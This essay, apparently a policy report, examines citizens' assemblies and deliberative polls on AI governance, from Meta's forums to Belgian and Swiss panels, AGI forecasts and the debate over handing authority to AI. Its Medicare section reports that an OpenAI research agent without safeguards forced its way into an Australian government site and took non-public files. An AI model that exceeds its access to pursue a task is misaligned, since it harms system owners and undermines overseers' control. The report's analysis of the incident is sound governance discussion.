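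In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States deliberated about AI agents at the Industry-Wide Forum, which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to risky uses when the proposal included safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. In both countries they preferred agents that adapt to a user's culture, provided that the agent asks about it rather than guessing from the user's location or language. Neither account gives percentages, so readers can't tell whether 51 or 90 per cent of participants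 held a reported view.

For the woman's benefits claim, that would let the system gather the bank statements and fill in the form, but she would have to read and submit it herself.

Meta also held a forum that month on AI glasses, which can record and interpret what their wearer sees. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports the answers of 319 Americans. Opposition to glasses that always process their surroundings and automatically select what to record rose from 55 to 73 per cent. Support for recording only on the wearer's instruction rose from 73 to 86 per cent. Participants liked some automatic uses, such as describing the surroundings to people with disabilities. Most wanted wearers to set their own rules in public and at home. At work and in schools, 80 per cent wanted the institution to set the rules, up from 63 per cent.

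Some of the smaller changes in these polls are less interesting than they look. Support for letting governments decide how people use the glasses in public rose from 32 to 39 per cent, but the share who didn't know fell from 11 to 3 per cent, and the average score hardly moved. Many of the new supporters had probably been undecided before, rather than opposed.

### Panels that wrote their own recommendations

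Belgium's government gave its citizens a freer task than a deliberative poll does when it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024. The presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, records that organisers posted 16,200 invitations, received 1,170 acceptances and chose 60 people by lottery, with extra places for the young. Members received €320 each and met in Brussels over three weekends between February and April. They began by trying out 15 AI applications and saying what they thought or felt about AI, and experts then responded to their points. The organisers left out technical explanations of how AI works because they saw citizens' expertise as social and human.

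The panel approved nine messages almost unanimously. Its members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and hoped the time it saved would go into better work, not just into cutting staff. They were surprised to learn that the EU's new AI Act treated deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) as low-risk, and asked for them to count as high-risk. They also wanted Europe to invest more in its own AI companies and lead efforts to reach global agreements.

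The Belgian panel wanted people involved throughout automated decisions, not just signing off at the end. It also wanted them to be able to explain decisions and step in. One argument was that a doctor who relied only on an AI system's judgement might overlook something that years of knowing the patient would have revealed. Some members replied that AI could make diagnoses more objective, since doctors make mistakes and may have ties to drug companies. The panel accepted AI in medicine but wanted the doctor to make the final decision, partly because people can be held accountable.

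Panel members raised the ideas of a universal basic income and a tax on profits from AI, but said they had not fully developed their view of the economy and that another panel should take up the subject. Two members doubted that they knew enough to include a message on the economy. Another agreed with the message on human involvement but abstained because he felt he had hardly been able to take part in the debate.

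The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland was smaller and started from a survey. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the centre, part of the technical university EPFL in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 people picked at random by the Federal Statistical Office. Of these, 734 answered questions about AI and 177 said they could attend all four days. Organisers drew 40 of the volunteers by weighted lottery, which lowered the share with a university degree from 49 per cent of volunteers to 38 per cent of members. The members met on two weekends in November 2025, heard from experts and two members of parliament, and chose five issues.

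The report lists 20 proposals under those issues. Members asked for a federal office for AI, an independent body to check that AI systems meet ethical standards, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They wanted a label certifying that a work was made by a person, and a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work. They also asked for more public money for sports clubs, scouts, theatre and dance, so that people would keep meeting one another.

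Other panels have had narrower or more local tasks. The US Public Assembly on High Risk AI concentrated on uses where a mistake could do serious harm, and an Irish jury of 24 people considered AI in healthcare. In Snohomish County, Washington State, 40 residents approved 35 recommendations in 2026. With a list that long, officials can adopt the cheapest ten and truthfully say they followed much of the advice. The Belgians' nine messages are easier to remember, but several contain a dozen ideas, so it is no easier to tell whether a government has followed them.

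### Friendlier to AI, and stricter about it

Citizens discussing different products in different countries asked for much the same things. They wanted to know when they were dealing with AI, to decide what it does with their data, and to have a person in charge of important decisions. The Belgian and Swiss panels both strongly emphasized teaching the public about AI, perhaps because their members had just spent several weekends learning about it.

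The direction of change was also similar. At all of Meta's forums on AI, researchers asked about AI's effects on the participant's everyday life, work and personal life, and combined the answers. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab gives the share who saw positive effects:

| Forum | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, chatbots | Brazil | 78% | 82% |
| | Spain | 66% | 75% |
| | Germany | 56% | 61% |
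| | United States | 50% | 54% |
| 2024, agents | Nigeria | 77% | 89% |
| | Turkey | 76% | 88% |
| | Saudi Arabia | 76% | 84% |
| | India | 71% | 83% |
| | South Africa | 63% | 64% |
| 2025, glasses | United States | 38% | 47% |

The share rose in all ten samples, though hardly at all in South Africa. Differences between countries were much larger than the effect of deliberating. Americans were the least positive in 2023, and those who met in 2025 started 12 points lower. Their forum raised the share by nine points, which left it below where the 2023 group had started. The decline in American opinion over those two years was larger than the forum's effect.

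In Belgium, agreement with the statement "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The panel had no control group, and its organisers warn against generalising from 60 people. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, yet the same people wrote a report warning of lost pay, rising unemployment and a shortfall in social security. They may have concluded that governments can manage the disruption, but a reader who saw only the survey would think they had stopped worrying about jobs. The Swiss participants also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end, and the change was statistically significant.

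People came to view AI more favourably without becoming more permissive. The Americans who discussed glasses became more positive about AI's effects on their lives, but much more opposed to glasses that record without being told to. In 2023, the share of Americans who agreed that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data rose from 57 to 69 per cent, even as their overall view of AI improved. People who know a technology mainly from alarming headlines may find, when they look closely, that it is more useful than they had thought and also needs particular rules.

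These results may be compatible with Tully and colleagues' finding that people who know less about AI are keener to use it, although the two seem to conflict. Tully and colleagues compared people who already differed in what they knew, whereas the forums followed the same people over a few days or weeks. Wanting to use a chatbot is also a different attitude from wanting the state to use AI well.

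It is also not clear that participants learned a great deal. In the glasses forum, the share who could identify a description of "frontier AI", the most advanced general systems, rose from 51 to 79 per cent, and the share who could define a hallucination rose from 38 to 55 per cent. Participants learned less about how AI works. The share who could say how AI models learn rose from 40 to 47 per cent, and the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose from 12 to 13 per cent. This gap matters little when deciding who should set the rules for glasses in a school, but it matters more when deciding how far to trust an AI agent with medical records.

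Something besides learning may explain part of the growth in optimism about AI. In all four countries in 2023, more participants had used ChatGPT or a similar tool by the end than at the start, and people often feel better about a tool once they have tried it. Others may have viewed AI more favourably because they enjoyed the weekend. Arnesen, Tai and Serban note in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that nobody has yet established how far the growth in optimism varies between demographic groups.

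### Who paid and who set the questions

Suspicion falls naturally on the organisers, since almost all of them had some reason to want the public to accept AI.

| Exercise | Who organised or funded it | Change in attitude to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2022 | Funded by the Research Council of Norway | More support for three government uses |
| Meta's forums, 2023–2025 | Organised by Meta with the Stanford lab | More people saw benefits in their own lives |
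| Belgium, 2024 | Organised by the foreign ministry | More trust, less worry |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | Funded by the EPFL AI Center and the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz | More favourable |

Company funding can't fully explain the warmer views, because they also appeared in a Norwegian experiment that no AI company paid for. *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, a project page from NORCE, the research institute that hosted the experiment, lists the Research Council as the funder. Participants in the forums that companies organised also reached conclusions the companies are unlikely to have wanted. After deliberating, 63 per cent of the Americans in the glasses forum opposed letting companies decide how people use the glasses in public, and 24 per cent were in favour.

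The companies' influence is easier to see in the questions. In 2023 Meta chose the four countries, all with many Meta users, and the forum asked what principles should guide how chatbots treat users. Participants in the glasses forum could say who should control the devices, which are of a kind Meta sells, but none of the published proposals was to keep them off the market. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials and supplied many of the experts. At the Industry-Wide Forum, academics and civil society groups vetted the materials. Vetting can correct a slanted briefing, but it happens too late to change the forum's topic.

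A company such as Meta has a legitimate reason to ask how people want its products to behave, but readers may take the answers for something broader. "Participants want control over their AI glasses" is a finding about people who had already been offered the glasses. A legislature might also want to know whether the same people would prefer a café where nobody wears them.

Public and academic organisers have interests too. The Belgian presidency saw AI as a way to make European industry more competitive, and its panel asked for more investment. At the Swiss assembly, a professor from the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory lecture and spoke again the next day, and the members later asked for lasting public funding for AI research, giving EPFL as an example. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people cannot always tell what has influenced them. Their request probably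 reflects both EPFL's influence and existing trust in universities. In a survey before the assembly, 57 per cent of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies.

Most researchers who study deliberation also believe in it. Fishkin and his Stanford colleague Alice Siu co-wrote the Norwegian paper, so the same lab was involved in every exercise here that used a control group. A policy brief from the University of Bergen draws on the Norwegian experiment to recommend deliberative events for national and EU policy on AI. None of this makes the numbers wrong, but a replication by researchers with no stake in the method, or an exercise organised by people who are sceptical of AI, would be more useful than another forum from the same team. In the glasses forum, one in five participants thought the online platform, which uses AI to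 moderate the discussion, sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

### Superintelligence and AI systems as members of society

Hardly any of these exercises dealt with the most advanced systems. The 12 questions on Meta's 2023 agenda concerned chatbots that already existed, and the Norwegians considered software for three government tasks. Neither the Belgians' nine messages nor the Swiss proposals mention superintelligence.

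The Swiss assembly came closest to discussing loss of control over AI. In the survey before the assembly, 63 per cent of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. A larger share, 81 per cent, worried about hacking and other malicious uses, and a slightly smaller share worried about jobs. When respondents chose up to two priorities for Swiss policy, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21 per cent of the choices, behind privacy at 36 per cent. But it was not one of the assembly's five issues, which were the role of the state, access and education, work, the traceability of content, and responsible practices. In the preamble, members adopted the motto "AI, good servant, bad master" and called for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own, but they did not propose what those limits should be or who would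 enforce them.

One possible reason is that members had to write proposals that Swiss society and politicians could carry out. A federal office or a levy fits that requirement better than a plan for controlling systems that foreign companies are building. The Belgian panel, whose brief was Europe's future, by contrast proposed global agreements on ethics, including the use of AI in armed conflict, on the climate impact of AI and on social justice. Its members saw that such agreements might slow Europe down while other powers pressed ahead, and suggested that willing countries start without waiting for the rest, as happened with landmines. This kind of agreement would be less effective against a danger that any one country outside it could create, but the panel had not set out to solve that problem.

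The glasses forum asked participants the questions about recording twice, once for the present and once for a world ten years from now in which many people wear such glasses. After deliberating, 16 per cent supported always-on recording in both cases, and support for leaving control with the wearer was 86 per cent for the present and 83 per cent for the future. The answers may have been similar because participants hold a principle that they would apply to any version of the technology, or because they imagined that the glasses of 2035 would be only slightly better than those of 2025.

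Asking for the user's approval is a sensible safeguard when an agent wants to pay a plumber, because the user knows whether the plumber came. It protects her much less when a system far more capable than she is presents a plan she cannot assess, and she approves it because the last 50 turned out well. The people in these forums who supported human approval were thinking of cases like the plumber's. It would be a mistake to cite their support as evidence that the public considers human approval enough to make a superintelligent system safe.

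Some of the reasons people gave would hold up better than others as AI improves. The Belgians feared that an AI system may overlook something a family doctor would notice, but that concern loses its force if the system becomes better at noticing. Their other argument, that a person can be held accountable, doesn't depend on the doctor being more skilled than the machine. A panel on advanced AI could ask members whether they would still want a human to decide if the human made more mistakes than the AI.

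The closest measure of how citizens see AI systems as members of society is their response to a proposal in the glasses forum that the AI assistant itself should decide how people may use the glasses. After deliberating, about two-thirds opposed this for public places and for work or school, and 70 per cent opposed it for private settings. Deliberation barely changed support, which stayed between 15 and 22 per cent. Most of these Americans did not want to give an AI system even this modest authority over people, although about one in six did.

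Meta's 2023 agenda also included the questions of whether chatbots should be humanlike and whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them, both of which concern what is good for the user. The Swiss assembly urged people to keep human friends and avoid humanising AI. Its named speakers were a professor from the AI centre, a representative of the organisation CH++ and two politicians, and the programme had no session on consciousness or moral status. Nobody had asked the 40 members to consider whether an AI system could have interests, so their advice doesn't show that they thought it had none.

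## Which questions about advanced AI citizens could decide

Citizens' panels have said little about the most capable AI systems, mostly because organisers asked them about chatbots, glasses and welfare software. An organiser who wants a panel to discuss the most capable systems must choose which parts of the subject to give a few dozen lay people meeting over several weekends.

Governing AI involves at least four tasks: stating what society values and how much risk it will accept, diagnosing the fault when a system goes wrong, choosing an emergency response, and judging afterwards whether the institutions involved acted legitimately. Institutions act legitimately when they stay within powers and standards that the public accepts. Citizens are well placed to state values and judge conduct, because neither task depends on speed or specialist skill. They are poorly suited to diagnosing faults,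 and they can help in an emergency only by setting limits for officials beforehand.

### The Medicare break-in

An incident in Australia is a good test of this division. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the company had asked the agent to research medical spending, and that the agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. This time it retrieved both public and non-public files. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the files contained aggregated statistics and that the agent had not seen any individual's medical data.

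OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, and the public on 24 September.

| Task | In the Medicare case | What citizens could do |
|---|---|---|
| Stating values and acceptable risk | Whether companies may run agents without safeguards on the open internet, and how soon they must report a break-in | Decide, before any incident |
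| Diagnosing the fault | How the agent got in and what it read | Hear the findings |
| Choosing an emergency response | Whether to close the portal, and whom to tell | Set limits beforehand |
| Reviewing legitimacy | Whether OpenAI and the agencies behaved acceptably | Judge afterwards, leaving legality to the courts |

Lay people could not have diagnosed the fault. Services Australia's specialists did not confirm it until five days after the email, and they had help from penetration testers, who break into systems to find weaknesses. A panel also could not have met while officials were patching the portal and worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before they did.

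A panel that had met a year earlier, though, could have set a rule for everyone, such as requiring a company to report a break-in within 72 hours of learning of it, even if it doesn't yet know what the agent took. OpenAI would then have had to warn the agency by 15 August at the latest. The rule would not have covered the weeks before OpenAI noticed, and it might even give companies a reason not to look. Members would probably need an expert to point this out, and could then also require companies to search agents' records regularly.

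A citizens' verdict on OpenAI's delay in disclosing the incident would have added little. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's strategy chief, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts, and conceded that it should have spoken much sooner. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* also found the timing and method of disclosure inadequate.

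Citizens would be more useful where officials have a reason to be lenient with themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists Services Australia among the bodies that reviewed its own incident. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reported that auditors had rated the agency's arrangements for cyber incidents only "partly effective" two years earlier. The review found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, not for novel incidents of this kind. That may be fair, but a citizens' panel might still ask why a warning about a security hole went unread for almost 36 hours.

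Citizens could also say what a company should owe the public in future. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a proposed "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop harmful conduct by their AI models. A court can apply such a law, but Parliament has to decide roughly what counts as reasonable and whether an accident that exposed only statistics should be punished. Citizens could consider both questions without understanding how the agent got in.

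### Where values and facts mix

The four tasks assume that citizens can supply the values and experts can supply the facts. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that even scientists can't keep the two apart, because how much evidence they should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking a medicine for poison should want more certainty than someone checking belt buckles for defects. An expert who tells a panel that an AI system is "safe enough to test" has already judged how bad a mistake would be, perhaps without noticing.

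Members also can't say how much risk they would accept without some idea of how large it is. Suppose an AI system for sending out ambulances would save 40 lives a year in one region, but could also fail in any year and kill 400 people. If members count every life equally, the system is worth having as long as the yearly chance of that failure is below 10 per cent. One expert puts the chance at 2 per cent and another at 6. Their estimates differ by a factor of three, but both are below the limit, so the disagreement doesn't change the decision.

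Now suppose members decide that a death in a mass failure should count double, perhaps because a disaster would also destroy trust in the ambulance service. The limit falls to 5 per cent, which is above one expert's figure and below the other's. Because of how members chose to weigh deaths, the experts' dispute now matters, and the panel can't settle the question without deciding whom to believe.

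Citizens therefore need to hear the experts' estimates, see where their own limit lies and go back to the experts if it falls between those estimates. Organisers shouldn't ask them for their values on the first weekend and leave the rest to specialists. Citizens should also ask witnesses to separate what they measured from what they concluded. Marles told the public that the impact of the Medicare incident was "relatively minor". Anyone with the logs can check whether the files held only statistics, but whether the impact was minor depends on what one is worried about. Someone who cares mainly about privacy might agree with Marles, while others might object that an agent forced its way past a barrier.

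### Forecasters who answer different questions

Experts disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. According to Digg, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said on 25 November 2026 that the chance of "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028 was over 50 per cent, and provisionally estimated it at 65 per cent. Legg has used "minimal AGI" to mean an AI agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. Two days later, in a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones.

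The two men were forecasting different events, so a briefing would mislead members if it said that experts put the chance of AGI in the next few years at between 20 and 65 per cent. Matching an ordinary person is easier than surpassing every expert, so one person could consistently hold both views. Other forecasts add to the confusion. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to score such predictions, compares how several groups define what they are forecasting.

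| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | An AI agent with typical human thinking abilities | 65% before 2028 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | As likely before 2040 as after |
| LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters | AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | Median of 2050 |
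| *State of AI Report 2026* | AGI, without a definition | 2027 |

An honest briefing would show how every forecaster answered the same question about one event and one date, along with their reasons. Members could then see how much the forecasters really disagree. Some disagreement would remain, since different definitions alone are unlikely to explain why one forecast is 2027 and another 2050.

Members will also want to know whose past forecasts were right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) expected far too little progress. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders expected slightly too much. However, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small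 anonymous scorecard of the most prominent predictions, found that only one of the five it could settle had come true. Three of the four wrong predictions came from the company leaders Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk.

The two verdicts are easier to reconcile than they look, because on a scorecard of hits and misses, a prediction that comes true late counts the same as one that never does. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025 counts as a miss. Yet The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 90 per cent of the company's own code by September 2026. That figure covers one AI company rather than the whole software industry, but the delay fits Todd's advice to expect what company leaders promise in six months to take between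 six and 18. A briefing should therefore include how early or late each witness's forecasts have been, and note that Todd, who argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, was scoring his own forecasts too.

### Ranges, scenarios and conditions

Once the forecasts concern the same event, the simplest way to present them is as a range of probabilities. This works well when a decision depends on whether the probability exceeds a limit, as in the ambulance case, because members need only see whether the range crosses that limit. Ranges are less helpful when nobody can say how much weight each end deserves. A range of 10 to 60 per cent may come from two camps with opposite theories or from 30 people whose estimates are spread evenly across it. Members will also be tempted to take the midpoint, which isn't safe if one camp has the better argument.

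Scenarios, or descriptions of possible futures, help people think about consequences. A member who can do little with "20 per cent by 2029" may have a lot to say about a town where AI systems do all the office work and nobody at the benefits office remembers the rules. But detail makes a story more believable while making it less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group to estimate the chance of both a suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher figure, which can't be right, because a suspension can also happen without an invasion. Organisers should therefore use scenarios to test whether members would still want a recommendation in each future, not to show which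 future is coming.

A conditional recommendation has the form "if X is observed, then Y". Legg and Erdil could agree on what a government should do once AI matches human experts without agreeing on when that will happen. Members can likewise be firm about the response and leave the timing open, since it is uncertain. But they have to choose an X that someone can measure, and say who will measure it and who must then do Y. "If AI becomes dangerous, pause it" meets none of these requirements. "If an agent enters a government system without permission, the company stops that kind of test until an outside evaluator has explained how it happened" is much better because it names an observable event and says who must act.

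Even that rule would have failed in June, when the condition was met and OpenAI apparently didn't notice for weeks. Other conditions may be met too late for the response to work. If a government needs 18 months to pass a law and train inspectors, a trigger that gives six months' warning is little use. Probabilities then matter again, because members have to decide in advance whether to prepare. Australia plans to introduce its AI safety law in 2027. If Legg is right, minimal AGI will probably arrive by the end of that year, perhaps before any inspector has started work. A member who trusts Erdil's longer timeline would have less reason to hurry, but preparing early would cost her only some money.

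Some conditions also depend on what other countries do. A country can stop a test on its own territory but can't slow AI development everywhere, which is one reason people have proposed a global assembly on the pace of AI.

### May AI systems ever have the final say?

A citizens' assembly could almost immediately take up the question of whether people should hand authority to superintelligent AI, which was the subject of a public dispute in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, says that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over that authority. They argue that once AI demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than people do, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people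 should drive much less if the cars prove safer than human drivers.

Mills also collected Amodei's past remarks. In February, Amodei said of life-critical decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but elsewhere he said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, objected to any "handover" of society.

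Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported Amodei's reply for Newsweek. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task from start to finish. His examples of such tasks were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

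Those remarks mostly fit his distinction, since an AI system can make a life-critical decision in the course of a task. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* fits less well. It describes an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, which sounds more like governing. He offered this as one possibility, though, not a plan.

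**Definitions.** "Should humans surrender free will to AI?" and "Should AI be allowed to save lives?" are useless questions for an assembly, because hardly anyone would say yes to the first or no to the second. Amodei's distinction is better, but it doesn't settle the case of the benefits office, because processing a claim is a task while refusing one exercises public authority. An assembly would do better to define authority as the power to make decisions that take effect without a person's approval, and then consider who can undo those decisions.

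| Decision | Who sets the aim | Can a person reverse a single decision? | Can the public take the power back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | The passenger | Rarely in time | Yes, by cancelling the licence |
| Sending out ambulances | The health service | Sometimes in time | Yes, while trained dispatchers remain |
| Refusing a benefits claim | Parliament | Yes, on appeal | Yes, while trained staff remain |
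| Distributing a country's income | Partly the AI system | Only if people can follow its reasons | Uncertain, if its decisions also pay those who would have to overrule it |

The assembly's question could then read: *Should the law ever allow an AI system to make decisions that bind people without a person approving each one? If so, which decisions, on what conditions, and who must be able to take the power back?* Members could answer "never", or they could allow it for ambulances but not for parole.

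Citizens would need to know the error rates of AI systems and of people on the same cases, but they should also ask how well the whole procedure works, including appeals. Suppose 1,000 claimants are all entitled to a benefit, and everyone who is refused appeals. If officials wrongly refuse 5 per cent, 50 people appeal. A second official who is just as fallible but makes mistakes independently would wrongly refuse only two or three of them. An AI system that wrongly refuses 2 per cent would turn away only 20 people at first, but if it also heard their appeals, it would probably repeat its mistakes, and all 20 would lose for good. If an official heard those appeals instead, only about one would. In practice, officials find many of the same cases hard, so appeals would correct fewer mistakes than in this example.

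The briefing should also include the Medicare incident, as evidence of how an agent with a harmless task can behave when it meets an obstacle. It should also include evidence on whether people who supervise automated systems stay attentive.

**Witnesses.** Amodei and Altman may not make good witnesses for opposing sides. Altman has called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", but Castro suggests that the executives may be less divided in practice than in their rhetoric, and both run companies that sell automation. Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products, and Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with him.

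Organisers should choose witnesses by their answers to the question, not by their employers. The assembly needs someone who openly favours handing over authority, and such people seem to exist. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told Axios that the expectation of a handover is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though not everyone who shares it thinks it would be good. The assembly also needs an emergency doctor or road-safety specialist who can describe how much harm human error causes now, a lawyer who can explain how people challenge official decisions, and someone whom an automated system has wrongly refused. Some objections to handing over authority don't depend on how well AI performs. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to people and not to "robots" or "agents". Many citizens hold similar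 views, which an assembly that heard only engineers and lawyers would leave out. Whether an AI system could itself deserve a say is a separate question, because it depends on whether the system has interests.

**Trade-offs.** Amodei wrote that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. The principle is attractive, but following it without exception could cause harm. Members could test it by voting twice on each decision, once for today's systems and once for an imagined system that outperforms the best people on every available test. A member who would refuse both systems is defending a principle and should say how many ambulance deaths she would accept for it. A member who would refuse only today's system is objecting to its unreliability, and better evidence could remove that objection.

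Taking the power back also gets harder over time. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears less that machines will attack people than that people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. If an office dismisses everyone who can process a claim by hand, it may be unable to switch the system off, even though it still has the legal right to. Weapons pose a different problem, because a country that keeps people in charge of them may face one that doesn't. Amodei has argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. An assembly that meets for four weekends should probably leave weapons out and say that it has done so.

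A conclusion on the benefits case might read: *An AI system may refuse a claim if an official hears every appeal. If an independent audit finds that the system wrongly refused more than 2 per cent of entitled claimants in any quarter, officials take over all refusals within 30 days. The office must keep enough trained staff to do this. The permission ends after 18 months unless Parliament hears from a new panel and renews it.* Without renewal, only officials could refuse claims. Members who oppose any such permission should be able to publish their reasons beside the conclusion.

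### What companies and governments keep back

AI companies hold much of the evidence for such a decision and have some good reasons to protect it, but outsiders may soon see more of it. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops. An Australian parliamentary committee wants the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety (*Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, Xinhua, 2026). An evaluator or expert with this kind of access could read a confidential test report and answer an assembly's questions about it without handing over the document.

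Members would then have to trust the go-between, so they should know who appointed and paid her and whether the company could end her access. They should also know what the company has refused to disclose. Courts sometimes assume that evidence a party withholds without good reason would have hurt its case, and an assembly could adopt a gentler version. If a company won't reveal how often its agents break into other people's systems, members needn't assume it rarely happens.

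Citizens seldom need hazardous details, so these can usually be left out. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which examines government bodies on behalf of parliament, audited the cyber security of Services Australia and another agency in 2024. ANAO's *Management of cyber security incidents* explains that attackers use public information about weaknesses to choose their targets, so the auditors considered carefully how much to describe. They still published an overall verdict. OpenAI took the same approach in its email to Services Australia. It said that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, which is enough to judge how urgent the warning was but far too little to repeat the attack.

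Governments can use security as an excuse, though. In November 2026 the Australian government released its review's 18 recommendations but at first held back the report. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, suggested this was for reasons of national security. Some of the report may well have been sensitive, but its summary finds that OpenAI disclosed the breach inadequately and that the government's procedures didn't suit such an incident, and neither finding would help a hacker. A panel that met that week would have seen the recommendations but not the findings behind them. Someone other than the agency under review, such as an auditor or a judge, should decide what to withhold from panel members.

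### When to reopen a conclusion

Even a careful conclusion may rest on facts that change. On 23 November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages confirming how long its own departments had taken to pass the warning along. A panel that had blamed only OpenAI two weeks earlier would have had good reason to meet again.

An assembly could state in advance what would justify reopening its recommendations. Reasons might include new evidence that contradicts something members relied on, or the arrival of a capability they had assumed was years away. A change of government, a week of bad headlines, or pressure from a company that disliked the answer shouldn't be enough. Otherwise officials could keep reconvening panels until one agreed with them. To prevent this, the assembly could let an independent body decide when to reopen a recommendation, and require it to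 publish which fact has changed and which recommendation depended on it.

Fixed review dates help a panel catch changes that nobody reports. The right interval depends on what might go out of date. The rule that a refused claimant can appeal to a person rests mostly on a view about how the state should treat people, and might last for decades. The 2 per cent limit on wrongful refusals depends on how well AI systems and officials perform, so it needs checking about once a year. If Legg is right, a panel that met in December 2026 and set its next meeting for 2029 would probably reconvene after minimal AGI had arrived.

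Members of the original panel would know why they chose each condition, but by then they would have spent more time on AI policy than almost anyone they were supposed to resemble. A new panel would be more like the public but would take longer to get started. Organisers could select new people for half the seats by lot and ask the returning members to explain the original reasons to the newcomers, who could reject those reasons.

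## How the public could judge whether AI systems have interests of their own

The conditions in the benefits example protect claimants, officials and taxpayers. Whether the AI system also needs protection depends on whether it has interests. Citizens can't find that out by voting, and experts can't currently tell them. Meanwhile, companies keep deciding how to train, copy and delete AI systems, and a fair number of people already think some of these systems can feel.

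### What people believe

The AI, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) has collected American adults' views on AI sentience since 2021. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports 3,500 responses from one round in late 2021 and two in 2023. Respondents first read a definition of sentience that gave happiness and suffering as examples. In spring 2023, 19 per cent thought that some existing robot or AI system was sentient, 42 per cent thought none was and 39 per cent were not sure. The answers had not changed significantly since 2021, even though ChatGPT had come out in between.

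In 2023, 38 per cent of survey respondents supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69 per cent supported a ban on developing it. A person can consistently support both, because worrying that such a system would suffer is a reason to protect it and also a reason not to build it. The median respondent expected sentient AI within five years.

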